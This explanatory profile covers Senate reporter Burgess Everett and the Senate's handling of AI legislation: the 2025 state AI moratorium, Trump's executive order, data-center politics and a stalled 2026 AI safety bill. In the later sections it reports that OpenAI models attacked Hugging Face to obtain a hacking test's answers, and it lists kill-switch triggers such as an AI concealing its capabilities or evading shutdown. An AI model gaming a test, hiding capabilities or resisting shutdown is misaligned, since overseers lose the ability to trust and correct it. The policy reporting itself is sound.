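# Burgess Everett: Senate reporter at Politico and Semafor, and their coverage of AI legislation

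## Everett's career and the Senate beat, to 2024

Burgess Everett is a journalist who has covered the United States Senate since 2013. They worked first for Politico, a news organization that specializes in Washington politics, and since September 2024 have worked for Semafor, a news company that Ben Smith and Justin B. Smith founded in 2022. They are Semafor's Congressional Bureau Chief. AI is a small part of the job. In October 2026, just before the midterm elections, the top five headlines on Semafor's *Burgess Everett* page were about an ad buy in Mississippi, President Trump's welcome in Iowa, a poll in South Dakota, sanctions on Russia, and two rivals who might both end up as Ohio's senators.

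Readers interested in AI policy have reason to follow a Senate reporter because any federal law on AI has to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes and the majority leader largely decides what reaches the floor. Senate reporters ask senators what they would vote for and ask leaders what they have time to bring up. The answers are often the first public evidence of whether a bill can advance, and in 2025 and 2026 some of them concerned state AI laws and an AI safety bill. When Everett quotes a senator who says that AI is dangerous, or that regulating it is, the quotation reveals nothing about Everett's own opinion.

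### From local papers to the Senate

Everett worked at The Gazette in Maryland and the Portland Press Herald in Maine before joining Politico, according to the career summary Semafor (2024) published when it hired them. At Politico, they worked as a producer and covered transportation policy before moving to the Senate beat in 2013. They later became congressional bureau chief.

The Senate beat covers whatever the chamber takes up, but its constant focus is the senators, above all the two party leaders. Everett appeared periodically on WNYC, the New York public radio station, from 2015 to 2024. In January 2017 he discussed Chuck Schumer's style as the new leader of the Senate Democrats. In January 2020 he discussed Schumer's leverage in an impeachment trial under the rules of Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, and in April 2024 he discussed foreign aid and the renewal of a surveillance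 law.

Everett kept this interest in leaders after he left Politico. *Second-guessed but still in charge* (Everett, 2025), which he wrote alone, compares Schumer with the McConnell of 2021. In Everett's account, each leader dug in because his party wanted a fight, then concluded that its senators could not win. Everett could draw the parallel within the week because he had covered both episodes.

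### The filibuster and the 60-vote threshold

In Everett's first year on the beat, the Senate changed one of its central practices, the filibuster. A filibuster is extended debate that, for most bills, takes 60 of 100 senators to end. Until November 2013, the same threshold applied to the president's nominees to courts and agencies, and 76 of them were waiting for a vote. On November 21, Harry Reid, then the Democratic majority leader, told the chamber that Congress had lost "an unprecedented amount of time" to procedural hurdles and obstruction (Congressional Record, 2013).

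Reid lacked the two-thirds majority needed to end debate on amending the written rule, so he raised a point of order asserting that a simple majority could end debate on any nominee except one to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer ruled against him, as the written rule required. Reid appealed. Such an appeal needs only a simple majority, and the Senate overturned the ruling 52 to 48. This set a precedent that binds later presiding officers, although the text of the rule never changed. Republicans used the same steps in 2017 to extend the precedent to Supreme Court nominees.

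Joe Manchin of West Virginia was one of three Democrats who voted against Reid's change to the rules for nominees in 2013. He still opposed such changes after Senate Republicans altered the rules again in September 2025. Manchin, by then out of office, told Everett (2025), in *‘We need a comforter’*, that he had warned Republican friends that one change would lead to more. He said of such changes, "give them a little nose into the tent, they'll go for it all."

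The Senate has kept the 60-vote threshold for bills. In January 2022, Schumer tried to loosen the filibuster for a voting rights bill, but Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona joined every Republican to block the change. Nearly any new regulation therefore still needed votes from both parties.

### Two routes for a bill, 2021–22

With 50 Senate seats in 2021, Democrats had two ways to pass major legislation, one of which was to win over at least ten Republicans. On July 28, nine Republicans, eleven Democrats and one independent announced a bipartisan agreement in the *Senators’ Statement on Infrastructure* (2021), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The size of the group mattered because a bill backed by 21 senators from both parties reaches the floor with much of its coalition already in place. The Senate passed the infrastructure bill by 69 votes to 30 on August 10, and the House passed it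 in November.

The other way was reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority. A party with 50 seats can use it without the minority's votes, but needs all of its own. Democrats wanted a $3.5 trillion package, but in September 2021 Politico revealed that Manchin had proposed a $1.5 trillion limit to Schumer that summer. The Week's *Joe Manchin proposed a $1.5 trillion spending deal to Chuck Schumer* credits Politico without naming a reporter, so the story can't be credited to Everett on that basis.

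Progressives had been complaining that Manchin would not spell out his terms, but Schumer had known them since July and kept them to a small circle. Senate reporters missed Manchin's $1.5 trillion limit for about two months before publishing it, while the public argument over what he wanted continued. The Hill's *Manchin says his spending limit is $1.5 trillion* reported that he was surprised nobody had leaked the figure sooner. Manchin had also begun handing the document to colleagues to show that he had set his limits, so its publication probably suited him.

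In December Manchin sank the larger bill, which Democrats called Build Back Better. Columbia Journalism Review then criticized how reporters had covered it. It granted that sticking points deserve attention, since a policy has no effect until it becomes law, but argued that stories that follow each turn in the negotiations can lose sight of the policy and may even change lawmakers' incentives to act. It added that such stories can overreact, and that much of the first coverage had treated Manchin's refusal as final. This last criticism proved right on July 27, 2022, when Manchin and Schumer announced a narrower agreement on health care, energy and taxes that would raise $739 billion. MPR News' *Manchin, Schumer report abrupt deal on health, energy, taxes* (2022) called it an "unexpected turnabout". It passed the Senate 51–50 within two weeks, as the Inflation Reduction Act.

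Manchin later told Everett why he had returned to negotiations. After the 2024 election, as aides packed up the senator's office, Everett asked him to look back on the party-line bills for *Joe Manchin*, an exit interview Everett wrote alone for Semafor. Manchin said that after December 2021 he had been comfortable doing nothing, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed his mind by upending energy markets. Without the war, he said, "you'd never have seen IRA." "I was going to kill the whole bill," he said of the March 2021 pandemic relief bill, which he had held up for hours over unemployment benefits. He voted for it partly out of deference to a new president, but now thought he should have voted no.

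This is Manchin's memory of his own motives, offered while he was shaping his reputation, and Everett signals as much with phrases like "in Manchin's telling." It is still relevant to interpreting a vote count. From outside, the dispute over the relief bill seemed to be about the details of unemployment benefits, but by Manchin's account the bill was close to failing altogether.

### Sinema leaves the Democrats

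Sinema had been the other holdout of those two years. On December 9, 2022, Everett (2022), in *Sinema switches to independent, shaking up the Senate*, reported for Politico that she had left the Democratic Party. Sinema was the source, and she had planned the announcement. The Week's *Sen. Kyrsten Sinema leaves Democrats to become an independent* lists an opinion piece in the Arizona Republic, a campaign-style video and coordinated interviews with Politico and CNN. This kind of arrangement lets a senator choose the day and the outlets, and those outlets get the news first. Reporters often accept it, and it is a reason to look at what followed as well as at the announcement.

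Sitting senators rarely switch parties, and The Week counted only 17 switches since 1900. But Sinema said she would not caucus with Republicans, and the Los Angeles Times' *Arizona Sen. Kyrsten Sinema switches from Democrat to independent* (2022) described a move that could help her political brand and was unlikely to upset the Democrats' narrow majority. The majority did survive her switch, and she kept her committee seats through the Democrats. In March 2024 she announced that she would not run again, calling her approach to compromise "a model of the past."

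### Objections, committees and the calendar

Most bills never get this kind of floor fight. Their outcome depends on a few other procedures, which come up throughout Everett's later reporting.

The Senate can pass a measure by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single senator can block this by objecting. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, stopped a Democratic bill on Supreme Court ethics by objecting in June 2024. Senators also threaten to object to gain leverage on unrelated business. Everett (2026), in *Everyone wants something from Thune*, reported that Mike Lee and Rick Scott meant to object to the summer recess unless the Senate passed a voter ID bill. John Thune, by then majority leader, could have overcome their objection with a simple majority, but the Senate rarely holds a roll call vote on a recess.

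Before a bill reaches the floor, a committee usually holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committee margins can be so thin that one absence keeps a bill from advancing. In 2026 the farm bill could not get out of committee without McConnell, who was away with health problems, as Lisa Desjardins explained in PBS's *Senate faces packed, complicated agenda as midterms loom*.

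A sponsor whose bill cannot get floor time on its own will try to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to pass every year. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy. While the House was voting on it in June 2024, *Principals* (2024), Semafor's Washington newsletter, wrote that it might become "a Christmas tree for controversial amendments." Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group, was threatening to withdraw its support unless the bill stopped the Pentagon from paying for travel to obtain abortions. Opponents of state AI laws would later try to attach their own measures to the NDAA.

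The NDAA often passes in the lame duck, the session between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Desjardins expected the 2026 defense bill to wait until then, along with the farm bill and the surveillance law. Leaders who postpone a hard vote until after the election spare their members from defending it to voters, but they also leave only a few crowded weeks to hold it.

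### The move to Semafor

On June 13, 2024, Semafor announced that it had hired Everett as its first Congressional Bureau Chief, starting in September. He would break news on Capitol Hill and analyze politics and government in an election year. He would also appear at Semafor's live events and write for *Principals*, alongside the reporters Kadia Goba and Joseph Zeballos-Roig. The company presented the hire as part of a wider investment in Washington, which included a new general manager responsible for commercial growth in policy capitals.

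In a press release, Ben Smith, Semafor's editor-in-chief, called Everett "one of a handful of elite Washington reporters" and said he had been trying to make the hire since well before Semafor's launch. Everett said they were "impressed with Semafor's fair, thoughtful approach to journalism" and with its commitment to Washington, and were "eager to let the reporting speak for itself." Neither statement gave Everett's reason for leaving Politico.

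Semafor has ties to the AI industry, whose regulation Everett would later cover. Its advisory board includes Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. These seats are not evidence of influence over Senate stories, but readers of the AI coverage should know about the connection.

The move also changed the structure of Everett's articles. Semafor divides many of its stories into sections with fixed headings, a format it calls the Semaform. A story opens with "The News" or "The Scene," and "Know More" gives background. "The View From" gives another person's position, the reporter's own judgment appears under the reporter's name, and "Room for Disagreement" presents an opposing argument. Semafor used some of these headings in its announcement of Everett's hire, with a "View From Ben" and a "View From Burgess."

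In the "Burgess's view" section of the Manchin exit interview, Everett writes in the first person as one of the journalists who had covered the senator closely. They credit Manchin with a gift for shaping the news cycle and recall that he might pour a visitor moonshine one day and complain bluntly about their reporting the next. They also predict that, with a projected House majority of 217 to 215, any House Republican could soon play Manchin's part, though Manchin doubted that anyone would take the pressure.

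The headings are an imperfect guide to where opinion appears. Everett's comparison of Schumer with McConnell is analysis, yet it appears under "The News." In the exit interview, "Room for Disagreement" covers Manchin's advice for Democrats, and Everett uses it partly to argue that the advice deserves a hearing. Other pieces have no section for the reporter's view. The 2025 interview with Manchin is mostly questions and answers, and the closest Everett comes to a personal remark is the opening line, which says that reading the former senator's book felt like reliving some of Everett's own life.

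## The fight over state AI laws, 2023 to 2025

The Senate's first broad effort on AI produced a spending target and few rules. In June 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, called AI a "moment of revolution" and admitted that Congress was in many ways "starting from scratch," according to Jalonick (2023), in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*. He announced a set of policy goals, the SAFE Innovation Framework, and argued that committee hearings alone would not be enough, as Miller (2023) noted in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. With Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich he then held nine forums, at which more than 150 experts spoke. In May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap that set a goal of at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI work. On regulation, it mostly encouraged committees to consider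 bills. Lazzaro (2024) criticized that choice in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*. Young had not expected a sweeping law, and he explained why in *One GOP senator's case against a big AI bill*, a POLITICO Tech podcast interview by Steven Overly rather than Everett.

### A ban inside a budget bill

States kept passing AI laws, and in May 2025 House Republicans tried to stop them by adding a state AI moratorium to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would bar states from making or enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* that the clause surprised people who follow the tech industry and outraged state governments.

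The House clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reproduces that wording and presents a letter of protest from 260 state legislators. The ban would have suspended existing state laws as well as any new ones. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress usually replaces the state rules with a federal one, but the House clause offered no replacement.

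The ban also had a procedural problem. Republicans were using reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, and the Senate's Byrd Rule restricts that procedure to provisions that directly affect the budget, so a plain ban on state laws would not qualify. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years, according to The Texas Tribune. Cruz's committee released its text on June 5, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what the rules allow, accepted a version of it later that month, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

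Cruz's solution gave opponents a new argument. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, said that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk, not only the $500 million. A rural-state senator with no view on AI might still care a great deal about broadband. Even Cruz's own state stood to lose, because Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a wide-ranging Texas AI law.

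The Texas Tribune counted four Republican senators among the provision's strongest opponents: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Most of the 47 Democrats also wanted it removed, so a handful of the 53 Republicans could strip it out by amendment. The Dispatch reported that 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed it too.

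### The Blackburn–Cruz deal and the 99–1 vote

Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, the most vocal Republican critic. Their compromise, which Axios (2025) reported on June 30, cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. The second exemption mattered in Tennessee, where state law protects musicians against imitations of their voices. In return, Blackburn dropped her plan to offer an amendment removing the moratorium.

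The deal lasted about a day. The exemptions were limited because the text still barred state laws that burdened the use of AI, and advocacy groups argued that this could include Tennessee's protections. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected the term "burden" to set off so many lawsuits that they would create a different kind of patchwork. Late Monday, June 30, Blackburn called the language "unacceptable" because it gave states less room to protect children than the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill, would have, News From The States reported. She returned to her original plan and sponsored the amendment with Cantwell.

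Early on July 1, during the long series of amendment votes that reconciliation requires, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. A few hours later, he was one of three Republicans who voted against the whole tax bill, which passed 51–50. Trump signed the bill on July 4 without the moratorium, as Inside Privacy recounts.

The vote showed that the moratorium's text could not pass that night, but it did not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz himself voted to strip out the provision he had spent weeks defending. In his floor remarks, he said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement," and he partly blamed "outside interests" for its defeat. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the moratorium's supporters were going to lose and had little reason to go on record for an unpopular position.

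Semafor's *Senate passes Trump’s tax and spending cuts bill* (2025), which can't be credited to Everett individually, gave that day's 99–1 vote on the moratorium one sentence, but called the amendment one of the most consequential that senators approved. The rest of the story covered Medicaid, energy taxes and whether the House would accept the Senate's changes.

### One national rule or fifty

Microsoft and Meta had treated the moratorium as a top priority, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters point first to the cost of compliance, because a company that offers one model across the country may have to satisfy many different state laws, and a start-up has fewer lawyers to do it with. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute,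 a think tank that favors free markets, described "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up across the nation" in the institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*. Most of the measures in counts of that size were bills, few of which became law, but a company still has to track them in case they pass.

Supporters also cite competition with China. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-backed American Edge Project, told Axios after the vote that China would be "the one that benefits" from the absence of a unified national approach. This argument holds only if state rules would slow American developers enough to affect that competition, and Kelly's statement includes no estimate of the slowdown.

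Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, gave the most direct reply to the patchwork argument. He told The Texas Tribune that innovation was vital to American interests, but he objected to barring the states while Washington did nothing, which he said amounted to deciding on the public's behalf to "prioritize innovation over everything else." The patchwork argument supports passing one national law, but the moratorium would have barred the states before there was one.

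Other defenders of state authority pointed to laws that already worked, and Cantwell named those on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said her state would be unable to enforce new protections against AI-generated child pornography. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied against the provision, argued that new problems would appear over ten years and legislators needed to be able to respond. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made the older federalist argument that states can try out laws that Congress may later build on.

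Few people in this dispute opposed a national law, but they disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one. Each side claimed its approach would help Congress write the law. Linda Moore of TechNet, a trade association, said she looked forward to working with policymakers on a national approach under the Blackburn–Cruz text. Cantwell said removing the moratorium gave the Senate time to develop one. The harm from pausing state laws would be small if a federal law arrived within a year, but would be large after ten years without one.

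Blackburn was pessimistic on that point in her floor speech. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, and listed bills on privacy and AI imitation that had gone nowhere. There was at least one exception. That spring Congress had passed Cruz's bill requiring platforms to take down nude images, real or AI-generated, shared without the subject's consent.

### The defense bill

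Trump revived the moratorium on November 18, 2025, when he called for a single federal standard and complained of "overregulation by the States." His allies this time tried to attach it to the NDAA, the must-pass defense bill. The next day Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025), a scoop credited to the outlet rather than to Everett, reported that Jack Reed of Rhode Island was working to keep the moratorium out. Reed, who had a direct part in negotiating the bill as the top Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said states had to take the lead because Washington had so far failed to produce suitable legislation. An unnamed person familiar with the talks called the moratorium a "red line" for Democrats. In a letter on November 20, Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked Democratic senators to commit to opposing the defense bill (Office of Senator Markey,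 2025).

Unlike the tax bill, the NDAA could be filibustered, so Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass it. The moratorium now had to survive opposition from both parties.

Everett (2025) wrote alone about the dispute on December 1, in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*. Everett wrote that Washington would spend the month on health insurance tax credits but should not lose sight of the defense bill. House Republican leaders wanted to add the moratorium to the bill at Trump's request, while some Republicans and most Democrats objected. Everett predicted that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute stop the bill, and that Trump might act by executive order if they dropped the moratorium.

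Thune also sounded doubtful. "Both sides are kind of dug in," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. He added that the White House was looking for a version that preserved states' rights.

Both of Everett's predictions came true. Congress passed the defense bill without the moratorium, and Trump signed it on December 18, a week after signing an executive order on state AI laws. These were fairly safe predictions. Congress had passed a defense bill every year for six decades, and leaders could easily save this one by leaving out the AI language. Semafor had also reported on November 19 that the White House was considering an order if the moratorium failed. The December 1 article is more useful as a short account of the leaders' priorities, in which AI ranked below passing the defense bill, than as a forecast.

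By December 9 the moratorium had been dropped and Trump had announced that an order was coming. In *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, Everett (2025) gathered reactions from three Republican senators. Steve Daines of Montana said colleagues had thoughtful views on both sides and that he would "rather see Congress sort this out." Hawley opposed a moratorium but thought Congress should be "doing something." Rounds, one of the four senators who wrote the 2024 roadmap, said states were acting because Congress was slow.

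Everett concluded that the whole dispute "can be traced back to congressional inaction." Rounds supports this view, as do Blackburn and Reed, who had said much the same in July and November. Congressional inaction explains well why states were legislating. It explains the moratorium less fully, because that also needed a White House and an industry that wanted those state laws stopped. Everett attributed the moratorium's failure in the defense bill to divisions among Republicans. Republicans were divided, but even if they had agreed, Democrats could have blocked the bill.

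### What the executive order could do

Everett described the coming order as "aimed at banning state artificial intelligence regulations." That was a fair description of the aim, but the order Trump signed on December 11 banned nothing. Its text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), consists of instructions to federal agencies:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
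- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states unless they refrained from passing such laws or agreed not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
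- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs."

The order's funding provisions resemble Cruz's June text, but Congress had not voted for any such condition. Besides the usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws, the order argued that some states interfere with interstate commerce by regulating conduct beyond their borders. It also included Trump's claim that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

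A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) attacked news outlets for headlines saying that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. The state laws remained in force unless a court struck them down, a valid federal rule displaced them, or a state gave them up to keep its funding. Trump also asked aides to draft legislation for Congress, and told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, most data center infrastructure or states' own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

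In a June 22, 2026, commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The Commerce Department had not published its list, so the Federal Communications Commission had nothing to act on. The Federal Trade Commission's statement was more than two months late.

Colorado was the exception. The order helped to bring down the state's AI law, which was one of those it had singled out. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. State legislators also advanced a narrower replacement.

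Jung thinks federal oversight of AI has a firm constitutional basis, but he doubted that lawsuits alone would be enough. Each lawsuit challenges a single law, the challenger has to prove that law invalid, and in Colorado the government had relied on a private company to sue first. He concluded that broad preemption has to come from Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft AI safety bill would attempt such preemption.

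## Data centers and the stalled AI safety bill, 2026

The disputes of 2025 were about rules for AI software, but by the 2026 midterm campaign senators also had to answer for data centers, the buildings that hold the computers used to train and run AI models. A large data center can draw as much electricity as a city, and the local utility may have to build new power plants and lines to supply it. If the utility spreads that cost across all its customers, households pay part of it through their bills.

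President Trump responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary framework for data center developers to shield other customers from the cost of their power demand. On September 4, Everett (2026) reported in *Britt* that Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, wanted Congress to turn the pledge into law. He wrote the article alone, from an interview that week. Britt said she wanted developers to "go ahead and do it on their own" until Congress acted.

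A developer that finds a voluntary pledge too expensive can stop honoring it. A law could add penalties, although Congress would have to work around the states, which regulate most retail electricity rates. Jon Husted of Ohio, whom Everett called a vulnerable incumbent, had proposed codifying the pledge in the Senate, and Britt sounded supportive. The House had already advanced its own version with overwhelming support from both parties, but the Senate version was still a proposal. Britt did not seem to expect it to pass quickly, saying, "They don't call it an act of Congress for nothing."

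Other senators were working on narrower parts of the problem. Britt and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had a bill to encourage data centers to recycle water, and Tom Cotton of Arkansas had one on the centers' power sources.

### Local anger and the midterms

Some politicians proposed moratoriums that would pause the construction or approval of data centers. These were unrelated to the state AI moratorium of 2025. Britt opposed a national pause but said local communities should be free to turn data centers away. "We do not need a data center on every corner," she said. She argued that the projects could create jobs, reduce poverty and help the United States stay ahead of China, if the people living nearby wanted them.

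Trump had been much harsher that week, saying that places without data centers would end up "backwards and poor." Britt agreed with him about the race against China but said some communities might decide to leave room for other kinds of development.

Everett reported that Republicans elsewhere were moving further from the president. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who had signed a state AI law the year before, froze new data center approvals until the state could audit them. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a pause there. In Wisconsin, Representative Tom Tiffany was calling his Democratic opponent for governor "Data Center David" Crowley. Senator Roger Marshall said his constituents in Kansas were "on fire" against the projects. Democrats were also trying to turn local opposition against Republicans, and the Democratic nominee for governor in Britt's state favored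 a pause.

Britt had a party interest in the issue as well as a policy position, because she was a vice chair of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. Leaving the decision to localities is convenient for that committee because a candidate can oppose a data center at home without breaking with Trump on the national race for AI. Britt complained that people were using data centers as a "wedge issue" and said she feared "we will pay a price here." She may have meant a price for the country, the party or both.

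Everett's article has no section for his own view. He comes closest to giving one under "The News," where he writes that nuance "is not easy to come by on the topic right now," a judgment about the campaign rather than about data centers.

### Two warnings and a Senate draft

The AI safety bill grew out of fears about the models themselves. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, which is not credited to Everett, described the attack and the House bill that followed. The same week, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*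 (2026).

In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Ashley Gold, Semafor's senior tech correspondent, reported on September 10 that the resignation had jolted some lawmakers, in a story she wrote without Everett (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Her sources considered a bill by Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune the only one with a chance before 2027, and said the senators might introduce it within a week.

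The three sponsors gave the bill an unusually good start. Thune, as majority leader, could give it floor time, and Cruz chaired the committee that would mark it up. Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, could help find the votes it needed from her party. They could also build on a bill on AI innovation and accountability that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

Nobody had published the text, so outsiders learned about it from aides, lobbyists and the sponsors' remarks. Cruz said the legislation would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats." Klobuchar spoke more generally of "commonsense guardrails." AI companies and advocacy groups had seen enough of the draft to send comments to congressional staff.

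On September 15, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, that negotiators were debating a "duty of care," a legal obligation on developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was doing so. Such a rule does not have to list the tests a model must pass, which is useful when models change faster than statutes. Its weakness is that companies cannot be sure what "reasonable" means until a regulator or a court defines it.

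The draft would also let the federal government block models it considered unsafe and would preempt state AI laws, according to Stan's report on the bill. The blocking power matters to the duty of care because, without some such power, the secretary could do little about inadequate proof.

### How far to go

On September 11, a day after an optimistic first story, Gold (2026), again writing alone, reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators differed over how far the legislation should go. Gold still considered the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year, but expected "a rocky road ahead." Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, had begun to voice her concerns publicly.

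Cantwell was not one of the negotiators, although she had given them feedback. She objected to a light-touch approach, and to preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On the Senate floor on September 15, she called for strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards." Republicans on the committee could outvote her, but the bill would still need Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster. She and Marsha Blackburn had also led the 99–1 vote against the state AI moratorium.

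Her position tied negotiations over preemption to the strength of the federal standard. A stronger standard might persuade more Democrats to accept the loss of state laws, but it would be harder to sell to Republicans who doubted that Congress should regulate AI at all.

Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," and warned that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on AI development. His warning applies to the bill Bernie Sanders was preparing, which would ban superintelligence and pause development, but much less to the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft, which would reportedly let companies keep building as long as they took precautions.

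Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote for keeping the state AI moratorium in 2025, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but proposed that companies first work out how to regulate themselves and that Congress then write some of those rules into law. Senators who agree that the danger is real can still disagree about who should write the rules.

A House bill had already proposed a similar trade. The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, but it would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The preemption clause made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, Roll Call reported, even though House Republicans had sought ten years in 2025. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start."

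Anthropic may have been another obstacle. The financial news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that the three senators had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold. Punchbowl relied on unnamed sources, and Newsquawk's one-line summary does not describe the disagreements. Anthropic could have found the bill too weak or too strict, so the summary does not show that the company opposed regulation.

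OpenAI was urging Congress to hurry. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote on September 9 that lawmakers should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection" and that the policy window was open for now.

### The window closes

On September 16, a week after Lehane's post, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in Semafor's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance for Congress to act before the midterms was "essentially shut," though a few senators were still trying. The article combined Everett's beat with Gold's, since a technology bill's chances in the Senate had come to depend on how much time was left.

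Party leaders had given reporters the same impression. Thune told them on September 15 that he thought his work with Klobuchar was the "right approach," but that he was not sure it would get "any traction" with so much else going on. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote. Several senators said their party's policy lunch that day had not covered AI regulation in depth. House Republican leaders planned to stay in town for work such as the defense bill, "but not for AI work," according to the September 2 headline of Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around* (2026).

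John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold that he would seek unanimous consent that day for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch," a means of shutting a model down that companies would control rather than the government. He did not know whether anyone would object. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" to pass before the midterms, and probably in the lame-duck session as well.

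Kennedy's procedural reasoning was sound, since unanimous consent was one of the few routes still open in September. But Rand Paul of Kentucky objected the same day, Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul cited risks in the proposal and a need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt (2026) in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, which takes Paul's side and appeared on the conservative site Townhall.

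Paul's objection ended the attempt to pass the bill quickly. Kennedy could still pursue it through a committee or as an amendment, and other senators had not had to say how they would vote. Paul has not consistently taken one side in the AI debate. In 2025 he was one of the Republicans most opposed to the state AI moratorium, and a year later he blocked a federal requirement that would have left control with the companies.

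Solender (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to bring up their own AI bill for an ordinary vote. The bill would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI and assess dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it."

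### Who would hold the switch

The House had its own kill switch bill, but it gave the government control over when to use the switch. The bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The secretary of homeland security would decide when to use it, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. The homeland security secretary could also order a company to slow or otherwise restrain a model.

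*House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, an article on Lieu's House website, lists events that could lead to such an order:

- an AI conceals its capabilities or tries to evade a shutdown order;
- its conduct leads to at least ten deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage;
- people lose control of it.

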